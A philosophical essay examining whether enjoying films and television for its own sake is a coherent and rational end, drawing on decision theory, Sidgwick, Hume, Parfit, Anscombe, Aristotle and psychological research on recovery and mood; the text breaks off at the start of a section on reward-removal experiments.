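Someone who cares only about enjoyment can have coherent preferences. Suppose a man cares only about how many minutes he spends enjoying himself, and judges a gamble by its average. He expects 100 minutes from a film, 60 from a book and none from a walk. His preferences are complete and transitive because he is comparing numbers. They satisfy continuity because a 60 per cent chance of the film, with the walk otherwise, averages 60 minutes and is exactly as good as the book. They also satisfy independence. A coin toss between the film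 and the walk averages 50 minutes, while a toss between the book and the walk averages 30, and the film gamble stays better at any other odds, as long as both gambles use the same ones.

So even a man with enjoyment as his only terminal value can satisfy every axiom. But the same proof works for the man who counts grass, with blades in place of minutes, so consistency alone does little to recommend an end. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses the social theorist Jon Elster's distinction between thin and broad theories of rationality. The axioms belong to the thin theory, which starts from a person's preferences and the options open to her. A broad theory also asks whether her beliefs and preferences are themselves rational.

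Completeness is probably the axiom that tastes are most likely to violate. A woman may be unable to rank a string quartet against a comedy, yet not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a free ice cream to the comedy would make her prefer it, but she may still be unable to rank the two. This is a reason to doubt that rational people must have complete preferences, but not to doubt that she can enjoy either one for its own sake.

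### When a film loses its appeal

The viewer chooses a film over a walk on Monday and loves it. On Tuesday she could see it again, but she goes for a walk instead. She may seem to have contradicted herself, or to have no settled idea of what she wants.

Suppose someone values a first viewing of a film at 10, a second viewing at 4, and a walk at 5. She sees the film on Monday and takes a walk on Tuesday. Her choices are consistent because an outcome in the decision model is a whole course of events, which includes what she has already seen. The two viewings are therefore different outcomes, and on both nights she ranks a first viewing above a walk and a walk above a second viewing.

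Her values for the two nights together, if walks do not lose their appeal, are as follows.

| Monday | Tuesday | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Film | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Film | Walk | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Walk | Film | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Walk | Walk | 5 + 5 = 10 |

She does best by seeing the film once, on either night. If she saw it twice to stick to Monday's preference, she would lose a point. Nobody could use her change of mind as a money pump either. If the film were arranged for both nights, she would pay something to walk on Tuesday instead, but she would get a better pair of evenings and would not end up where she started.

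Without some limit, this defence would make any preferences consistent. The woman with the cyclic preferences could say that a film she chose over a book is a different outcome from a film she turned down for a walk. Someone who defends the axioms therefore has to say which differences between outcomes count. Having seen the film before clearly counts, because she knows the ending and has heard the jokes. It is much less clear why it should matter to her whether the alternative was a book or a walk, though it might if she would spend the whole film regretting the book. So even to apply the thin theory, we need some opinion about what it is reasonable to care about, which is a matter for the broad theory.

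### Aiming at enjoyment and missing it

A consistent aim can still be self-defeating. Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that someone about to play a game usually wants the pleasant excitement of the contest and has no wish to win. But he will not get much excitement unless he comes to want victory, at least for a while, which playing usually makes him do. If he keeps his mind on his own pleasure throughout, he never becomes eager enough to enjoy the game fully. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism: the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim".

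The hedonist replied to Butler that people acquire desires for other things in order to enjoy satisfying them. Sidgwick's player does this. The paradox adds the condition that the acquired desire must take over for a time. A player who never stops treating victory as a means to pleasure plays poorly and is probably bored.

Sidgwick did not think that this happens with every pleasure. He found the effect scarcely visible in passive sensual pleasures. A glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasures of eating is no less hungry for it. Sidgwick's examples of the paradox come from active enjoyments:

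- Many middle-aged Englishmen, he says, claim to like their work better than their leisure, but they would probably stop liking it if they did it with one eye on the pleasure.
- People enjoy study most when curiosity makes them forget themselves.
- An artist gets intense pleasure from his work, but he seems to get it by being absorbed in an ideal of beauty and not in the pleasure.

Passive entertainment does not fit neatly on either side. A detective series is like a warm bath in that watching it takes little effort, but like study in that much of the enjoyment comes from curiosity. Someone listening to music while she cooks can keep asking herself whether she is enjoying it, but if she does this every two minutes during a detective series, she will lose track of the plot.

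It does not follow that she should stop wanting to enjoy the series. Suppose the episode is worth 10 to her if she is absorbed in it and 6 if she keeps checking on her enjoyment. Her desire for enjoyment then gives her a reason to stop checking. Sidgwick likewise said that the pursuit of pleasure is not necessarily "self-defeating and futile" but "self-limiting", since a rational person who aims at pleasure will sometimes put the aim out of sight. He did not think this was difficult, because people all too easily forget their original goals while pursuing the means to them. In his opinion, ordinary people put pleasure out of mind to about the right extent "in the case of amusements and pastimes of all kinds".

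Sidgwick also describes an "alternating rhythm" between thinking about pleasure and thinking about other things. A theatregoer might do this without noticing. She chooses a play because she expects to enjoy it, forgets about her enjoyment when the curtain goes up, wonders in the interval whether she is enjoying it enough to stay, and forgets again when the play resumes.

Sidgwick thought that people cannot ordinarily make themselves curious or eager by an effort of will, but that they can put themselves in situations where those desires will arise. For example, a man who is bored with his life takes up some scientific or useful work just to have something to do. The work irks him at first, but in time he comes to care about the result. Fiction is a much easier case, because the writer has already designed the story to make the viewer curious. The viewer only has to pay attention for ten minutes.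 If she is still indifferent after that, the writer is probably at fault.

In *States that are essentially by-products*, Elster describes a more extreme form of self-defeat, which affects states that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Nobody can bring about such a state intelligently and intentionally, because the attempt prevents it. His example, in a book chapter of the same title, is spontaneity. People who try to be spontaneous are acting on a plan, so they fail.

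Enjoyment in general is not a state of this kind, since people buy cinema tickets every day in order to enjoy a film and then enjoy it. Some ingredients of enjoyment are closer to what Elster had in mind. A viewer cannot surprise herself with a twist she has thought up, and she would find it hard to laugh by trying. But a screenwriter can deliberately surprise her or make her laugh, and she can deliberately choose his film. A good deal of what people pay entertainers for may consist of states they could not produce in themselves, though this does not include spontaneity, which no one else can supply.

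Aiming at enjoyment does little harm when it guides someone's choice of what to do, or when the pleasure is a simple sensual one. It does harm when they keep attending to their enjoyment during something that needs their attention. It also rules out the few pleasures that depend on not caring about one's own pleasure at all. Sidgwick's example was the exalted feeling that accompanies complete self-sacrifice. He admitted that someone whose supreme aim is their own happiness cannot have that feeling, but he thought it too rare to matter much. Enjoying entertainment such as a comedy does not depend on it.

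### Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The man who counts blades of grass has consistent preferences and no trouble satisfying them. If something is wrong with his end, it must be that it makes no sense. David Hume would have denied that the end is contrary to reason. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief that something exists or that something is a means to an end. Even then, strictly speaking, the belief is unreasonable, not the passion.

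If Hume is right, the viewer need not defend her enjoyment against the charge that it makes no sense. But this defence is rather disappointing, because it works equally well for counting blades of grass or any other eccentric goal.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit invented a case to show that Hume's view is too permissive. He imagined a man who cares a great deal, and equally, about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, even though he has no false beliefs. The man knows that the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one who feels it. His preferences at any one time are also consistent, since one can represent them by giving every future Tuesday a weight of zero.

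The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man, and the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and replies to it. In one version of the case, the man's attitude changes at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an operation for that day. This version is confusing, because it is almost as if a new agent took over his body every Tuesday and tried to undo the old one's plans. Street therefore also considers a man she calls Indy, who is still indifferent to the pain on the Tuesday itself. Some quirk of his constitution makes him detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might be detached from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't really suffer, so scheduling operations for Tuesdays no longer seems so foolish.

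The reply is that Indy cares about how pain feels, not about which day it is. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. Like most people, he prefers to have pain when it feels less bad. Testing the attitude Parfit had in mind requires suffering that feels as bad on Tuesdays as on other days. Suppose a machine will give Indy either intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

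Determined followers of Hume can still answer that this man is very strange but not irrational, and it is hard to see what further argument would persuade them. But the example does not support the view that *enjoyment* makes no sense as an end. It works only because readers assume that how an experience feels is worth caring about and that the day of the week is not. Parfit (1995), in *Interview Derek Parfit*, made a similar point about people who put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. He said that moving the ordeal further into the future will not make it any less painful at the time.

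The example also helps show which differences between outcomes count. A woman who wants comedies on Fridays and documentaries on Sundays is like Indy if she is tired on Fridays and enjoys comedies more then, because her preference follows a difference in her experience. Her preference would be as arbitrary as that of the man who ignores Tuesdays only if she knew she would enjoy the documentary more on a Friday and still cared only about the name of the day.

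### Where the reason to watch comes from

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) describes the wider disagreement between *desire-based* and *value-based* theories of reasons. According to desire-based theories, all our reasons for acting come from our desires or aims. On the simplest version, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfil a desire she has now. On another, she has a reason if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. According to value-based theories, which Parfit prefers, her reasons for acting come from facts about what is good or worth achieving, and the same facts give her reasons to have the desires.

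On both kinds of theory, the viewer usually has a reason to watch her series, but they explain it differently. On the simplest desire-based theory, she has a reason because she wants to watch. On Parfit's view, she has a reason because she would enjoy watching and would be restless if she didn't. Her desire to watch may make those facts true, but it is not itself a reason.

The two explanations give different answers when someone still wants a thing he no longer enjoys. For example, a man who was bored throughout the fifth season of a show may still feel a strong desire to watch the next episode of the sixth. On most desire-based theories, the strength of his reason depends on the strength of his desire, so he has a strong reason to watch it. On a value-based theory, he has hardly any reason unless the episode would be good in some way. The value-based theory seems closer to what he would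 say the next morning. A desire-based theorist who favours deliberation can reply that the man would lose the desire if he thought clearly about how the last season went. That may be true of him, but some desires persist even after a person has thought clearly about them.

### Anscombe's demand and Quinn's radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a person cannot want something without seeing some good in it. She suggested that anyone who disagrees tell someone "I want a saucer of mud". The listener will ask what the mud is for. If it isn't for anything, he will ask what is desirable about having it, and he will not understand the answer that the speaker simply wants it.

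*On Desiring the Desirable* quotes two conditions for wanting something from Anscombe's book. The person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and the good he has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good, though he can be wrong about whether the thing has it. Someone who wants to see a film because he expects it to be funny meets both conditions even if the film turns out to be dismal. Anscombe calls a description such as "funny" or "pleasant" a *desirability characterisation*. According to Kirwin's *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (2023), Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant held versions of this view, and Anscombe and Donald Davidson revived it in the twentieth century.

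Warren Quinn's example of the radios supports Anscombe. Quinn imagines being disposed to turn on every radio within reach, without wanting to hear music, the news or anything else. In the decision model there is nothing wrong with him, since a utility function can assign 1 to a radio that is on and 0 to one that is off. Turning them on even counts as a terminal value, because he expects nothing from it. But it is very hard to believe that this disposition gives him any reason to turn on a radio.

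Ulrike Heuer has used the example against the Humean view that all reasons come from desires. *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* (2014), another blog post, defends the Humean by proposing that being disposed to bring something about is not enough for desiring it. A person desires something only if she has that disposition *because* she is disposed to take pleasure in the thought of getting it and displeasure in the thought of not getting it. If the man takes pleasure in the thought of the radios being on, it is less obvious that he has no reason to turn them on. If he doesn't, he has only an urge, and the Humean never claimed that urges give people reasons. Besides, someone can hold that every reason depends on a desire without holding that every desire gives a reason.

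That last point is correct, so the radios do not refute the Humean. But the man seems to have a compulsion until the proposal adds pleasure, which makes him somewhat easier to understand. Pleasure in the *thought* that the radios are on is also rather thin, and Anscombe might still ask what he likes about it. A more ordinary example is someone who turns on the television whenever he enters a room but neither watches it nor likes the noise. He resembles Quinn's man much more than he resembles the viewer with her series.

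In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman rejects the view that we must see some good in whatever we do on purpose. He complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. Plenty of people have watched a terrible film in a foul mood because it was terrible. If Velleman is right, an end can be intelligible without meeting Anscombe's demand, which would make the viewer's case easier. The harder question is whether she can meet that demand if Anscombe is right.

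### Whether "it is enjoyable" is a good enough answer

On the face of it, a person can coherently pursue enjoyment as an end. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, describes a man who runs for a bus to get to a concert, and who wants to go because he enjoys concerts. It would be obtuse to ask him why he wants what he enjoys. (Whether his answer also proves that enjoyment is his terminal value is a separate question, about how to tell ends from means.) Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, makes the same point about someone queuing for a roller coaster. When he says that the ride is fun, anyone who asks why he would want to have fun has not understood how people explain what they do.

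Millgram adds that "fun", as Anscombe would understand it, describes what is good about riding the roller coaster. The man queues to get a ticket, and he gets the ticket to go on the ride, but he does not go on the ride to do some further thing called having fun. On this reading his end is the ride itself, and saying that he rides because it is fun does not make the ride a mere means. Millgram thinks that a good deal of misguided leisure comes from treating fun as an objective, which is close to Sidgwick's warning.

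We can also ask what is fun about it. The rider may say that it is thrilling, and then explain what kind of thrill it is. Anscombe herself allowed the question "But what is the pleasure of it?" This matters for odd cases. If the man with the saucer of mud says only that he enjoys having it, we understand little more than before, but we do understand him if he says he likes the smell because it reminds him of the river where he grew up. Most viewers can easily say what they like about a series, such as the heroine, the jokes, or not knowing who did it.

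Gosling, who is more suspicious than Millgram, suggests that pleasure and health may simply be like breakfast, such familiar things to pursue that nobody questions them. Suppose he is on holiday and looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If asked what is good about breakfast, he may agree that it is enjoyable and keeps him going through the morning, but he wanted it as breakfast and had never thought about those reasons until then. Anscombe could say that "breakfast" is itself a desirability characterisation, but Gosling remarks that it would then be hard to exclude "lunch" and "tea".

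Watching television is often like this breakfast. A couple switch it on at eight because they always do. If asked, they might truthfully say they enjoy it, but they did not have enjoyment in mind when they switched it on. Their behavior is not senseless, and Gosling says that in such cases a person has merely not given the matter much thought. So some passive entertainment does not have enjoyment as its end, even when people enjoy it.

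Still, "it is enjoyable" explains more than "it is breakfast" does. An appeal to familiarity works only for familiar activities. Enjoyment can make sense of unfamiliar ones, as it did with the mud. Gosling's own account of chess shows why. A learner keeps trying to move his knight, and we might ask him why for three different reasons:

- We may want to know his purpose. He might say that he is threatening the queen.
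- We may want to know whether he has thought about how the move fits into a wider plan.
- We may want to know what attracts him. It might turn out that for him the pieces are knights in armour and stone castles, and that he is thrilled when one leaps over the other.

Gosling grants that answers such as "it's fun" or "it's thrilling" have a special standing when the question is about attraction, since we can only dispute them or ask for more detail. They lack that standing when the question is about purpose or planning, and he denies that "it's healthy" has it in any of the three cases. If he is right, enjoyment meets Anscombe's demand better than health does, which is surprising because people usually think watching television needs more justification than exercising.

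Gosling qualifies this by noting that someone can know that something will be pleasant and feel no attraction to it. He usually enjoys a philosophical discussion once it gets going, but the prospect rather repels him. He may still make the later enjoyment his purpose. A woman who drags herself to the opera, certain that she will love it by the second act, is in the same position. She meets Anscombe's demand because she sees something good about going, but when she says "I'll enjoy it," she isn't describing any pull she feels beforehand.

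Gosling also doubts that a rational being must find anything attractive. He imagines people who reason carefully and organise their lives around preserving life and extending knowledge, but who have no words for attraction and cannot say what appeals to them about either goal. He admits that they are chilling, but does not think it evident that they are mistaken. If they are rational, then there are rational ends that nobody can explain by saying what is appealing about them, which leaves some room for Hume's view. But this would not count against the viewer, who can say what appeals to her.

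### Hughes and the old films

An end can make sense without being worth pursuing. Adrian Piper uses this point against the Humeans in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, where she lists ends that they have to exempt from rational criticism. These include howling at the moon, counting blades of grass (an example from John Rawls), and lying unwashed in a hotel bed with nothing but codeine and old Hollywood films, while well-paid employees wait on you and run your financial empire (an example from a biography of the tycoon Howard Hughes). A Humean can call these ends pathological in a psychiatric sense but not irrational, and Piper thinks there is clearly some connection between pathology and irrationality.

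She also argues that if only the desires we already have can justify what we do, then philosophical discussion can never justify our adopting a new end that answers to none of them, and arguing about what is worth wanting is pointless. This is a good objection to the simplest desire-based theory. It is weaker against the version that appeals to informed deliberation, because discussion can bring facts to mind, and a person who takes them in may find that he wants something new. But whether he does depends on how he happens to react. If Hughes had learned all the facts, thought them over and still wanted to keep watching, he would have no reason to stop under this theory either.

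Hughes is a useful case because his end includes passive entertainment and because he could have met Anscombe's demand. Old films are enjoyable, and codeine presumably was too, so others could understand what he saw in them. If his life was irrational, the fault seems to be that he gave up nearly everything else for old films, including his health and other people's company. Watching them doesn't seem to be a fault in itself, since a woman who watches the same ones on a Sunday afternoon is doing nothing odd. A Humean can criticise Hughes for what he gave up if he still cared about it. If he had truly stopped caring, only someone who thinks there are reasons for having ends, as Piper and Parfit do, can say he was making a mistake. Even then, the mistake would be to care too little about health and company, which is compatible with enjoying old films for their own sake.

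## Whether amusement is always for the sake of something else

Perhaps hardly anyone enjoys old films for their own sake, though it can make sense to do so. Most people who watch a film in the evening have work in the morning, and the film may only be a way to get ready for it. Aristotle argued something like this in the fourth century BC, and psychologists who study television make similar claims today about stress, mood and burnout.

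### Aristotle on amusement and rest

Aristotle's argument comes from the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks what kind of activity happiness consists in. He thinks it must be one that people choose for itself, because a happy life lacks nothing, and he considers two candidates, virtuous action and pleasant amusement. He offers some evidence that people choose amusement for itself. They can hardly choose it for its results, since it does them more harm than good by making them neglect their health and money. For example, a viewer might start a third episode at midnight, knowing she will be tired at work.

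He nevertheless denies that happiness consists in amusement. His main argument is:

1. Amusement is a kind of rest.
2. People need rest because they cannot work without a break.
3. So rest is for the sake of activity.
4. So amusement is for the sake of activity, and it is not the end.

Aristotle thinks it would be silly and childish to work hard all one's life for the sake of amusement. He quotes the sage Anacharsis, who recommended amusing oneself in order to be serious.

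Amusement often rests people, but it is not a kind of rest in the way that a nap is. When the viewer watches her series on a Thursday after nine hours at the office, she is plainly resting. When she sleeps until ten on a Saturday and watches two episodes before lunch, she has nothing to rest from. And when she is exhausted, she would rest better by going to bed.

People cannot work without a break, but that may not be why they take one. People need food to stay alive, yet someone who orders a second slice of cake is not trying to stay alive. So (3) does not follow if it means that people rest *in order to* work. It may only mean that rest is useful for work, which is true. But the viewer's work is also useful for her evenings, since her salary pays for the television. If each is useful for the other, their usefulness alone cannot show which is the end.

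Aristotle has other reasons for putting activity first. He says that serious things are better than amusing ones, and that a good person, who is the best judge, finds virtuous activity the most desirable. These are claims about what is worth wanting, not about what people want. He grants that tyrants spend their leisure on pastimes, and he dismisses them as poor judges, like children who think their own treasures the best in the world. But a tyrant who cares for nothing except his pastimes has amusement as a terminal value, just as a miser has money. (Aristotle also argues that even a slave can enjoy bodily pleasures, though nobody thinks a slave can be happy. Few readers would now accept the second half of that, and following a story is not a bodily pleasure anyway.)

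The step to (4) also relies on an ambiguity in the word "end". By "the end" Aristotle means happiness, the one thing for which people do everything else, and it would be odd to go through school, work and illness for the sake of a detective series. But people can want something for its own sake without doing everything else for it. Aristotle allows this in the first book of the *Ethics*, where he says that people choose honour and pleasure for themselves as well as for the sake of happiness. The viewer could likewise watch her series for its own sake and still think it a small part of her life.

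### Leisure and music

The *Ethics* chapter leaves open what people should do when they have no work to rest from. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that leisure is better than occupation and is its end. He says people should not spend their leisure on amusement, because amusement would then be the end of life. He thinks amusement belongs to the working day, when people are tired, and that they should take it at suitable times, as a medicine. Leisure has its own pleasure, which busy people miss because they are still pursuing something they don't have.

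Aristotle assigns music to leisure. The Greeks taught boys reading and writing because these help with business and running a household, drawing because it makes them better judges of art, and gymnastics because it makes them healthy and strong. Music does none of this, so he infers that earlier generations must have taught it for enjoyment in leisure. He cites Odysseus, who says in Homer that life offers nothing better than a hall full of guests, sitting in order and listening to a minstrel.

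These guests enjoy their entertainment passively while someone else performs, and Aristotle sees nothing wrong with that. He even asks why boys should learn to play music, when the Persian kings listened to others play and the poets never have Zeus sing or play the lyre himself. He answers that people who have never played make poor judges of music. He wants the boys to delight in noble melodies, and not only in the part of music that every child and even some animals enjoy.

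So an evening of listening can be medicine for one person and a use of leisure for another. Aristotle says as much when he asks whether music serves education, amusement or intellectual enjoyment and replies that it seems to share in all three. This describes the viewer's week much better than the argument in the *Ethics* does. On Thursday she watches the series as medicine, and on Saturday, when she is alert and wants to see how the plot fits together, she is at leisure. Aristotle would probably have thought a detective series too low for leisure, but that objection would concern the quality of the series and have nothing to do with rest.

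The *Politics* also describes amusement as relieving past toil and serving no future good, whereas in the *Ethics* people rest so that they can act later. The description in the *Politics* better fits Thursday evening, when the viewer is thinking about the day she has had and not about Friday's meetings. Aristotle adds that people often amuse themselves "also for the pleasure's sake". He thinks that those who make amusement their whole end mistake a lower pleasure for the higher one that belongs to happiness, but on this account amusement is still their end.

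In *What Work Is Really For*, Gutting (2012) defends Aristotle's view that people work in order to have leisure. Gutting understands leisure as productive activity enjoyed for its own sake, and suggests that art, sport, love, and eating and drinking might all qualify. He compares this with Bertrand Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), which argued for a much shorter working day. Russell thought that city people had taken to passive pleasures, such as the cinema and the radio, because work used up their energy, and that with more free time they would return to active ones. If he were right, amusement would be mainly a remedy for work. But retired people generally watch more television than employed people do. Some of them may be tired for other reasons or lack company, but they cannot be resting for the sake of work.

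### Recovery from work

Psychologists call what Aristotle called rest *recovery*. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* describes it as the process in which the bodily and mental systems used at work return to their usual level once the demands stop. Recovery is supposed to make people more motivated and better at their jobs, just as Aristotle thought we rest for the sake of activity. An important part of recovery is *detachment*, which means not thinking about work while away from it.

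Rieger and Bente (2018), in *Watching down cortisol levels*, tested whether films help people to recover. They recruited 60 students at a German university, 42 of them women. After a ten-minute wait, the students spent about 20 minutes on mental arithmetic and 40 general-knowledge questions while a camera recorded them. Each student then watched about half an hour of film, and the researchers assigned 20 students at random to each of three films:

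- *Hitch*, a romantic comedy with Will Smith
- *The Pursuit of Happyness*, a more serious film, also with Will Smith
- a calm nature film cut together from two documentaries

Afterwards the students rated how relaxed they had been and how much they had forgotten about work. They also gave saliva samples before and after the film so the researchers could measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress.

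| | Comedy | Serious film | Nature film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertaining (1–5) | 4.30 | 3.73 | 2.12 |
| Relaxation (1–5) | 4.08 | 3.43 | 3.40 |
| Detachment from work (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.18 | 2.76 |
| Mood after the film (1–9) | 6.80 | 5.25 | 4.60 |
| Cortisol | no clear change | no clear change | fell by about a fifth |

The comedy relaxed students more than either of the other films did. It also distracted them from work more than the nature film did. The serious film fell between the two on distraction and did not differ reliably from either.

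Cortisol, however, fell only in the students who had watched the nature film, the one they found least entertaining. This may not mean much, because the arithmetic and the quiz had made the students feel worse and more tense but had not raised their cortisol, so the films had little stress of that kind to remove. Students with more cortisol at the end also felt more energetic. Still, if the viewer wanted only to calm her body, she would have some reason to prefer a film about glaciers to her series. She might reply that she wants to *feel* rested, in which case the comedy is the better choice.

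A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence about ends is that Rieger and Bente chose the films, so their results concern how films affect people, not why people watch them. People can benefit from an activity without doing it for that benefit, as most do when they walk to the pub and the exercise helps their hearts.

The results may even fit the opposite view. The most entertaining film was also the most relaxing, and among all the students, those who enjoyed their film more tended to be more relaxed. In *Entertaining Media Use and the Satisfaction of Recovery Needs*, Reinecke, Klatt and Krämer (2011) gave 160 people a work task and then assigned each of them to play a video game, watch a recording of one, watch an animated clip, or do none of these. People who reported more recovery also felt more energetic and did better on a cognitive test, and enjoyment statistically mediated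 the link between recovery and energy. Statistics of this sort cannot show which came first. But if a film rests people partly because they enjoy it, then someone who wants to rest needs something she would enjoy anyway. Her need for rest may explain why she turns on the television, but it doesn't explain why she enjoys detective shows.

People also watch television when they ought to be working. Reinecke and Hofmann (2016), in *Slacking Off or Winding Down*, followed 215 people through 1,094 instances of media use in daily life to study procrastination as well as recovery. A student who watches four episodes of a show the night before an exam is probably not watching for the sake of the exam, even if he calls it a break.

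### Mood repair

A rival explanation is *mood management theory*, which the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann developed in the 1980s. It holds that people choose television programmes to end unpleasant states and reach more pleasant ones. As Bowman (2012) explains, both boredom and stress count as unpleasant states, because a bored person has too little stimulation and a stressed person has too much.

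In a 1984 experiment, Jennings Bryant and Zillmann made some students bored and others stressed, then let them watch television. According to Bowman, the bored students chose exciting programmes, such as football highlights or a game show, and the stressed ones chose more relaxing programmes, such as a travel documentary or an orchestral concert. The finding about stress is less certain, because Rieger and Bente cite the experiment in one place as showing that stressed people tend to choose soothing programmes, and in another as showing that they may not.

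An earlier experiment fits the theory less well. In *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare*, Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff put people into a bad, neutral or good mood, then left them in front of a television, supposedly to wait. They could watch a situation comedy, a game show, an action drama or nothing. People in a bad mood avoided the comedy, watching significantly less of it than people in a neutral mood, though they should have watched the most if people simply choose whatever will cheer them up. A defender of the theory can say that they expected the comedy not to work, perhaps because jokes at someone's expense don't comfort a person who has just had a bad time. That is plausible, but if both choosing and avoiding comedy count as mood repair, the theory becomes hard to test.

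It also doesn't easily explain the appeal of sad films. The students who watched *The Pursuit of Happyness* ended up in a worse mood than those who watched *Hitch*, yet people pay to see sad films. Rieger and Bente, following other researchers, say these films let viewers feel moved or inspired and reflect on their lives. If so, some viewers want something besides a good mood.

Even if mood always affects what people watch, it does not follow that they watch for the sake of their mood. Hunger makes bread more attractive, and eating bread ends the hunger, but a hungry man wants the bread. Joseph Butler made much the same point against the hedonist. Similarly, a bored viewer may want to see the match because boredom has made football more appealing. Some people do choose a programme in order to change their mood. A woman who puts on a cartoon after a funeral to stop crying before her children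 come home is using the cartoon as a means. Calling all viewing mood repair assumes that everyone watches for a reason like hers.

### Watching so as not to burn out

Conscientious people often say that they relax in order not to burn out. There is some evidence that relaxing helps. *My Mind is Working Overtime* cites a meta-analysis in which detachment from work had its strongest negative associations with burnout and fatigue. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, since exhausted and anxious people find it harder to stop thinking about work. People can also fail to detach for different reasons, such as being upset by a quarrel with a colleague or being interested in a problem at work.

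Spencer Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, doesn't believe people who say they do fun things so that they won't burn out. He was speaking to effective altruists, who try to use their time and money to do as much good as possible. He agrees that fun might prevent burnout, but thinks this is almost never why people have fun. He thinks people value several things for their own sake, but their friends or their philosophy approve of only one or two, so they present the others as means to the approved ones. He regards this as self-deception rather than lying.

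Greenberg's survey gives him a little support. Of the effective altruists who answered, 80 per cent said their own happiness was an "intrinsic value", Greenberg's term for a terminal value, as did 74 per cent of his American sample. So most of these altruists did not claim to care only about improving the world. Greenberg warns that such values are very hard to measure, and the survey did not ask people why they watched television.

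Some evidence also suggests that people feel a need to excuse their viewing. In *The guilty couch potato*, Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden surveyed 471 people online. Their results suggest that people whose self-control is worn out are more likely to see their television or video games as procrastination, and that the resulting guilt is associated with less recovery. This would make it useful to tell oneself "so I don't burn out", whether or not it is true. The survey cannot show whether guilt makes rest less restorative or whether people who rest badly feel guilty afterwards.

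Greenberg is probably right about most evenings, but not about all of them. A junior doctor might want to keep reading about her patients, but her supervisor has warned that she will make herself ill unless she takes Wednesdays off. So she watches whatever is on, looks at the clock, and goes to bed at ten feeling that she has done what he asked. She watches to avoid burnout, but someone who has been looking forward to the finale since Monday watches for a different reason.

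The thought of burnout may also serve to justify taking time off. A man with a great deal to do may wonder whether he should take an evening off, and decide that he can because he will work better after it. He still has to choose how to spend the evening, and he chooses the series because he likes it. It doesn't take much self-deception for him to say later that he watched it so as not to burn out, but he is then giving his reason for thinking the evening permissible as if it were his reason for wanting it.

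### What evolution explains

The viewer might know about all these benefits, but she may never have heard of the ones that evolutionary explanations describe. If people enjoy stories because that enjoyment helped their ancestors survive and have children, it can seem that the real purpose of stories is to help people survive or have children.

Steven Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), argued that much of art has no such function. He compared it to cheesecake. People evolved a taste for the sweetness of ripe fruit and the richness of fat, which was useful when food was scarce, and then invented a cake that supplies both in doses not found in nature. Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake" because he thought it stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language. He was more willing to see a use for fiction, which can show people what might happen to them in a predicament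 and how various plans would turn out.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2001), in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*, gave fiction and the arts a larger role. They asked why people everywhere spend time on invented events, when false information should be useless to them. Their answer was that some activities change the person rather than the world. A child who pretends to run away from a monster gains nothing immediately, but she may be developing abilities she will need later. Stories may similarly develop an adult's understanding of other people, by providing experiences that would be rare or dangerous in real life.

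Pinker and Tooby and Cosmides disagree about why people enjoy stories and music, and the evidence does not settle which of them is right. But neither answer would make the viewer's enjoyment a means. Consider the argument that it does:

1. People want to follow stories because this desire helped their ancestors to reproduce.
2. So people follow stories in order to reproduce.

The "because" in (1) refers to how the desire arose, while (2) is about what people are trying to achieve. By the same reasoning, couples who use contraception would be trying to have children, since sexual desire evolved through its effect on reproduction. Their desire is just as real even though they are trying to avoid having children.

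Natural selection helps to explain why the viewer's utility function in the decision model gives 0.5 to enjoying the story, but it does not add descendants to her list of outcomes. If she learned that the series would not teach her anything useful or help her to have descendants, she would have no reason to be disappointed, because she had not been hoping for either. Tooby and Cosmides do not confuse what a behaviour evolved for with what the organism wants. They have stressed in other work that organisms carry out the behaviour that selection has built into them, and do not try to maximise their offspring.

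Their theory gives some reason to expect people to want stories for their own sake. The benefits of pretend play, if there are any, arrive years later, and no four-year-old could foresee them. A child who played only when she could see the use of it would hardly play at all. So if play does have these benefits, children need to want to play without knowing about them.

Someone might still deliberately seek the benefit proposed in an evolutionary explanation of amusement. If stories do improve people's understanding of each other, for example, a shy man might learn this and start reading novels to get better at conversation. He would be reading for the sake of something else, but only because he had adopted that purpose himself.

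### Taking away the payoff

The obvious way to test whether people or animals do something for a reward is to take the reward away. Psychologists have done this with looking, listening and play. In the best-known experiment on looking, in 1953, the American psychologist Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a box with two doors, one marked with a yellow card and the other with a blue one. If a monkey pushed the correct door, it opened and the monkey could look out for a short time. The monkeys learned which colour to push, even though they got nothing else for it.

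*Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article, reviews this and many similar experiments:

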